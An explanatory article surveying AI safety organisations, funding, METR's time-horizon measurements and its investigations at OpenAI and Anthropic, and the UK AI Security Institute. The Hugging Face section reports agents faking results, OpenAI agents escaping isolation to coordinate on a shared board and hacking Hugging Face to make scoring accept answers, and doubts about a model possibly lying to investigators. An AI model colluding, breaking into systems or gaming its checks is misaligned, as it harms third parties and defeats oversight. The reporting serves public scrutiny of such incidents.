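# Organisations and researchers preparing for advanced AI, and how their work compares with popular futurism

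## Who prepares for advanced AI, and how many they are

Preparedness work is meant to help people foresee, measure, prevent or respond to the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems much more capable than today's. The people who do it test AI models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make models reliable, estimate how fast the technology will improve, and write plans for governments. Most of them call their field AI safety, which is also the name used in published counts of its size.

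Futurists are writers and speakers who make broad predictions about technology, including AI, for the general public. Ray Kurzweil is the best-known example. A preparedness group, by contrast, should produce something that other people can check or use, such as a test result, a dated probability or an emergency procedure. The two kinds of work overlap. Executives who employ safety teams also give interviews about the next decade, and some professional forecasters campaign for the policies that their forecasts seem to justify.

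### Seven kinds of work

| Kind | What they do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Test AI companies' models without belonging to those companies | METR, Apollo Research |
| Government institutes | Test models and advise officials | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Company teams | Test and protect the models that their own employer builds | Teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
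| Independent alignment researchers | Study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people give them, and how to contain systems that do not | Redwood Research, Alignment Research Center, university groups |
| Forecasters | Estimate what AI will be able to do, and when | Epoch AI, AI Futures Project |
| Policy planners | Work on laws, standards and crisis plans | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
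| Funders and training programmes | Pay for the work and bring new people into it | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, MATS |

Plenty of organisations fit more than one row. Epoch AI, for instance, both forecasts and runs its own tests of models.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might measure a model's ability by recording how many of fifty computer-security tasks it completes, or measure its tendency to cheat by recording how often it does so on a task with no honest solution.

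Safeguards, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen, stop a model from doing harmful things or helping people do them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The two can fail separately. A criminal may get round the filter on a model that does exactly what its user wants, and a badly aligned model may do damage that nobody asked for.

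Forecasting brings in two more terms. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: if a forecaster gives 20% to each of fifty events, about ten of them should happen. The Brier score grades a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

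Lower scores are better. A 5% forecast scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if the event happens, close to the worst possible score of 1, and 0.0025 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. One bad miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in twenty. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to a long run of such events will average 0.0475, with an occasional 0.9025.

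### From a handful of people to about 1,100

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, was founded in 2000, and the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005. For years, the two employed most of the field. Funding was slow to come. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes from Facebook, gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute around 2015 and $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, in 2017. In 2021 Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had just started.

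Growth sped up around 2020. Zvi Mowshowitz, who helps the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants, struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. He reported in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that by 2025 the fund had more good applications than it could support (Mowshowitz, 2025).

The main public headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people working full-time were doing technical research in 2025 and another 500 were working on governance, policy and advocacy, up from estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. About three quarters of the technical groups on McAleese's 2025 list began in 2021 or later.

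McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations. For each one, McAleese read the team page on its website, checked LinkedIn, looked at its publications, and then made what McAleese called an intuitive guess at its number of FTEs. The technical list has 70 organisations and 629 FTEs, of which 604 were at groups still active in 2025. The governance list has 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. The version McAleese posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has slightly different totals (620 and 489), which gives an idea of how imprecise the figures are.

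McAleese then fitted curves to the data from 2010 to 2025, which show annual growth of 24% in the number of technical organisations, 21% in technical staff, and roughly 30% on the governance side. These rates are less reliable than the headcount because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. The model therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company started. This makes the early field too big and the growth since then too slow. The model shows about 50 people in 2015, but a reader who was around at the time remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. The governance rate is also odd because McAleese fitted a straight line, which cannot grow by a constant percentage each year. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 estimates gives annual growth of about 26% for technical work and about 70% for governance,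 though part of that rise comes from a more thorough search.

### Why the count is probably too low

Most readers who objected thought McAleese had missed people. One pointed out that each new edition of the count had raised the estimates for earlier years, and inferred that the true number was 50% to 100% higher than the current count. That would put the technical field alone at 900 to 1,200. Another, an academic, said the list counts people who work at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it leaves out most Chinese institutes and university researchers who work on the same problems without the label. McAleese accepted the point about the label.

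The largest gap in McAleese's count is at the AI companies. It lists 40 technical FTEs and no governance staff at Anthropic. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news reports after the companies declined to give their own numbers. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic and 373 across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which together have more than 11,000 employees. McAleese counts 105 at the same four companies. Using Glass.ai's figure instead would raise the field's total from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400.

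The definitions differ, however. Glass.ai used a broad one that included temporary fellows and people who hunt for software bugs for a reward. Even so, Olson's column, which Mint republished as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, quotes Anthropic as saying that 119 "materially understates" the true number, because safety work runs through all its main teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low. None of the three offered a better figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from uncounted staff and how much from a generous definition of safety.

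Other entries in McAleese's list are too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, is listed with 25 FTEs, but a member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on the risks of very advanced AI, since the centre also covers ethics and the humanities. The China AI Safety and Development Association is listed with 10, but it is a network of existing Chinese institutions with no staff of its own and almost no budget, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). The notes are by a contractor who spent several weeks of spring 2026 trying to map the whole field for MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. They also describe Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group with 34 employees, which is missing from McAleese's list and would be among its largest governance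 entries.

The MATS project set out to find every organisation and estimate its staff and spending, almost entirely from public information. Its notes are useful mainly for the difficulties they describe. One person held senior positions at four organisations, because he had funded many young groups and then joined their leadership, so adding up team pages would count him four times. Many websites were for projects that someone had started one weekend and then abandoned. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers in several fields, spends an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort on AI, and it is unclear how a headcount should treat that share. The contractor was not listed on any team page. MATS was due to publish a formal report later in 2026 but had not done so by early December, so McAleese's figures remain the best available for the field as a whole. Well over a thousand people probably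 did this work full time in 2025, though the true number depends heavily on what one counts inside the companies and universities.

### The neighbouring field of AI ethics

McAleese's governance list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs each. Both are better known for work on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and workplace surveillance. Researchers usually call that field AI ethics, and its relations with AI safety are often cool. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI systems are hurting now. Some safety researchers dismiss ethics work as non-technical and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future.

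In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how far AI ethics and AI safety research engage with each other. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, and had a language model score each one on how seriously it dealt with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. Of these papers, 95.4% did neither to any real extent. Open attacks on the other field were rare, but more than four times as common in ethics papers (1.48%) as in safety papers (0.34%). Only 59 papers made a serious attempt to combine the two fields' concerns.

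The exact shares are uncertain. When the researchers scored a sample themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model at first. Agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. The main result would hold even if the shares were well off, but it is surprising given how much the fields have in common. Safety and ethics researchers both worry about opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak regulation. Their work overlaps most directly on alignment, where safety researchers have methods for training a model on human values and ethics researchers ask whose values those are. Technical work on robustness hardly ever crosses between the fields.

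### Who pays

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, which distributes mainly Tuna and Moskovitz's money. Its public grant lists add up to about $400 million for AI safety in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in the same year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million. Very few people decide where all this goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, put their number at 30 to 60 worldwide and expected them to be directing more than $1 billion a year soon. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that, with so few of them, much of the new money could take years to spend. (80,000 Hours, a careers charity, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient.)

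Critics see a problem in that concentration. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has traced much of the money behind hundreds of advocacy groups to a small circle of donors. Weiss-Blatt is largely right about the donors, and the funders' own figures support this. Sacks's claim that the donors manufactured distrust also needs evidence about what changed the public's mind, which a list of grants doesn't provide.

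A newer worry is that the money increasingly comes from the companies under scrutiny. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those promises at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient had given in total. Anthropic has since listed its shares and, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, has also pledged 5% of them. None of this money is certain to go to AI safety. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add $40 billion a year to American giving, but that figure covers every cause.

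Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives an example of this dependence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if those valuations fell by 80% within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's 10% estimate for such a crash but thought the real chance was higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because money would be less useful to the field if AI had stalled.

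ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* found that independent AI safety groups in China have almost no money, although the country has 539 billionaires. Chinese law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes independent organisations hard to fund, so the state, universities and firms that sell safety services do most of the work.

### Training and hiring

More funding does not quickly produce more researchers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the scarcest resource was senior people who could supervise beginners. Organisations that cannot spare anyone to train a newcomer hire only people who need little training, and they rely on the word of colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Fellowships of a few months have become a main way into the field because they let a mentor watch someone work.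 Several employers said that even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. MATS runs such a fellowship and has an interest in this conclusion, but Garg (2026) gives a similar account from outside, describing in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* months of applying for junior posts in the field, mostly without success.

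Policy groups train people too. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places where its alumni went that year. The companies also recruit established academics. In June 2026, Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* named three economists and two philosophers who had recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One of them was Kasirzadeh, co-author of the study of AI safety and AI ethics. Economics and philosophy professors typically earn $80,000 to $124,000 in the United States, and Anthropic pays an entry-level research economist nearly three times as much. The companies also offer access to models that outsiders can't study, and each hire leaves one fewer expert to check the companies' work from outside.

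## METR and the measurement of AI capabilities

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much frontier models can do on their own. It began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became an independent organisation under its present name in December 2023. Beth Barnes and Chris Painter lead it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the AI companies it works with give it free tokens, the units in which they bill for model use, and access to their models. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as tests, so a company that fell out with METR could stop part of this work, although it couldn't cut METR's salaries.

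METR's best-known product is a chart of the length of tasks that public models can complete. METR publishes the underlying data, which outsiders have examined many times. In 2026 METR also investigated events inside two AI companies, but the companies had a large say in what it could examine or publish.

### How the time horizon works

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, including Barnes and Painter, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it is hard to tell from an ordinary benchmark score what a model could do in practice. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model spends on it, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

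METR gives the steps in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. A program can score each one automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
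3. It connects the model to suitable tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. It finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

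ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. The number *α* is higher for more capable models, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. At *p* = 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is the time *t* for which *α* = *β* log₂ *t*.

Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December 2025, makes a good example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes log₂(289/27) ≈ 3.42 doublings. Over that distance the logarithm of the odds falls from ln 4 ≈ 1.386 to zero, so *β* ≈ 1.386/3.42 ≈ 0.405. A one-hour task is log₂(289/60) ≈ 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon,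 which gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.405 × 2.27)) ≈ 0.71

Opus 4.5 should therefore succeed in about 71% of its attempts at one-hour tasks. Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third, and the same curve gives a 43% success rate for an eight-hour task.

These percentages are averages over many tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task ended the same way, compared with the 60% or so they would expect if the runs were independent. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than a 50% success rate might suggest.

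The 27-minute figure is also less reliable than the 289-minute one. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it rarely solves. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 had about the same 80% horizon as older models. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

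### A doubling time that has nearly halved

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for some well-known models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

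In March 2025 METR reported that the best model's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. By early 2026 the data pointed to a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth a year. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

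The recent part of the trend is harder to measure than the early part. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models failed. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's best estimate of its time horizon was 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, and METR's David Rein warned that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

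With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and changed them much less for older ones. In May it added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The horizons still rose steeply. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra judged her forecast of the horizon from seven weeks earlier much too conservative.

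For the November update, METR added tasks that would take people far longer, along with some that have no single right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

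METR's own staff judged the designs, and there were only two tasks, but the results fit what is known about training. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a reward for success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and less well for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The 3.6-month doubling time may therefore apply to the kind of work that companies find easiest to train for. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI is a normal technology, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that models did badly on them.

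### Objections to the chart

Nathan Witkin, the chart's harshest critic, argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His main complaints are that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers.

METR concedes most of the criticism of its tasks. Hardly any penalise mistakes or involve a scarce resource, and none requires working with other agents. METR scored each task on sixteen kinds of "messiness". The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Models did worse on the messier tasks. In a follow-up, METR found that models' scores were substantially lower when it judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic test.

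The human times are also weak. METR typically has about four attempts per task, and for 29% of tasks it had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate instead. The data is thinnest for long tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the context that a professional already working on the project would have.

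If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same, because multiplying all the horizons by a constant doesn't change their rate of growth. The doubling time would be wrong only if the errors grew or shrank with the length of the task. That could be happening for long tasks, where METR relies mostly on estimates. Witkin's objections are therefore strong against reading "12 hours" as twelve hours of somebody's job, but much weaker against the claim that models improved very quickly between 2019 and 2025, when the horizons were short enough for METR to time people properly.

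METR's defenders also point out that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. In a discussion at Transformer, Witkin replied that those benchmarks have the same faults, since many of their figures for how long tasks take people are guesses and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. The method works badly in at least one field, as METR found that the time people needed to answer questions about videos was a poor predictor of which ones models got right.

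Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, took the tasks and human times as given and asked whether METR had fitted the right curve. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart.

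Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results better than METR's on tasks they had left out of the fitting. The difference was mostly in models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's general ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's chart seems to be a good record of which models are more capable, and by roughly how much, even where its labels in minutes and hours are questionable. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend.

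The trend is a poorer guide to the future. Moss fitted four curves to METR's data, and they matched the past equally well but gave widely different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty might flatten out again, or climb steeply, among tasks longer than those METR has now. The agreement between METR's two public sets of results adds little support, because they share 155 tasks, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cautions against treating them as independent replications.

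### Benchmark tasks and real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released in November 2026, allows a rough comparison with real work. It reports that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

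Naam is clearly right about the level of the time horizon. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the middle of OpenAI's two ranges, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours by February. The growth rates are closer. OpenAI's figures imply a doubling time of about five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast. The calculation is crude because it uses only four success rates, all of them OpenAI's own estimates. Naam also found that the 80% horizon in OpenAI's work grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts, which matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

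METR has tried to measure AI's effect on real work directly, by having software developers do some of their tasks with AI and some without. In early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down. METR's later data suggest that newer models speed them up, but the method no longer works well. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to do that work without it. Others now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a less useful measure of productivity. METR had to look for other evidence, the best of which was inside the companies.

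### The Hugging Face investigation

In May 2026 METR published a *Frontier Risk Report* based on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies also contributed their most capable internal models. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR then proposed that outsiders should lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents and be able to run the models involved and study the training data.

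OpenAI let in three people: Cotra, METR's chief scientist Hjalmar Wijk, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a shared message board and used it to work together. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* puts the traffic at more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had been giving them computer-security tests, some of which were impossible, and the break-in was part of their search for ways to make the automatic scoring accept their answers.

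Three people could not read that much material in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous", because it was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, the investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had.

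According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been hacking through other systems for about two months. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the team had six days on site. For the other weeks, readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report, which covers the whole period in less depth. Even so, METR's 91-page report was the fullest account available, and it included details that embarrassed OpenAI, which had invited METR to investigate.

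### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic was larger and addressed a harder question. METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research. If AI is doing much of the work of improving AI, AI development may be heading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones with little or no human help.

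METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed people at Anthropic about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

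Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

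The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choices METR made in the analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from every developer were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which are also the tasks where METR's chart shows the fastest gains.

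METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. The guess is loose, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. For the most part, people were still running the research with AI as an assistant, although staff described early signs of AI contributing more independently.

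Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers, estimating in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these estimates very little weight because people had answered quickly, with emoji reactions, and because a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and its questions were too coarse.

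METR's team does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, though he was surprised that the result surprised them. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the finding means full recursive self-improvement is possibly less than a year away. His view relies partly on METR finding no important bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

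### Depending on the companies

Outsiders can't check the Anthropic study the way they checked the chart. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but not to describe all of the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. The missing evidence matters because the case is weaker when based on the released models alone. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at those models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump and otherwise progressed at its old pace.

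Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up, which would add to the risks METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a government body, or a second evaluator bound to secrecy, couldn't see the full version.

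Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid because few people are qualified to do these studies and the companies hire many of them.

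Yet the access produced information that the public would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. METR saw the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's own policy.

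METR has publicly contradicted companies that host it, at least twice in Anthropic's case. But it can investigate only what a company agrees to show it, and only for as long as the company agrees. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. After a separate three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood reported gaps in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the gaps that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full Anthropic report.

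## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's research body for testing frontier models. It works with the country's intelligence agencies and has more public funding than any similar body abroad, but like METR, it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

The idea for the institute came out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in a New York Times feature, republished by The Indian Express, that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded and still chairs it, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

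The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it, saying the new name would reflect its focus on national security risks and crime. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a team to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and making child sexual abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work wouldn't change, and it mostly didn't. The institute was already testing models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities in May 2024, when it also coordinated an international scientific report on AI safety. Since the name change, it has kept publishing work that has little to do with crime or national security, including studies of whether chatbots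 misinform voters and how rewording a question makes a model flatter its user less.

The institute faced a bigger upheaval in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister, abolished its parent ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations.

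### Money and staff

The published figures for the institute's funding seem to conflict. Mint reported that it got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The New York Times gave a figure of £360 million in May 2026. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That promise doesn't explain the gap between £240 million and £360 million, because The New York Times published its figure five months earlier.

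The £66 million is a yearly rate, and the other figures cover longer periods. At that rate £240 million would last more than three and a half years, so it can't be what the institute spent in 2025. The £360 million is probably everything the government had committed since 2023, including the £240 million. That is a guess, but it fits the dates, and if it is right, the October promise brings the total to about £480 million. An Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, gives some separate support for the yearly figure. It puts the American counterpart's budget at about $10 million, or one-eighth of the institute's, which implies that the institute's budget is about £60 million.

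The institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Its £66 million budget comes to £660,000 per employee, but nobody below the senior leaders earns more than £145,000. Unless the headcount leaves people out, most of the money must go on other things, presumably computing power and outside research. Many of the staff turned down far higher pay at AI companies.

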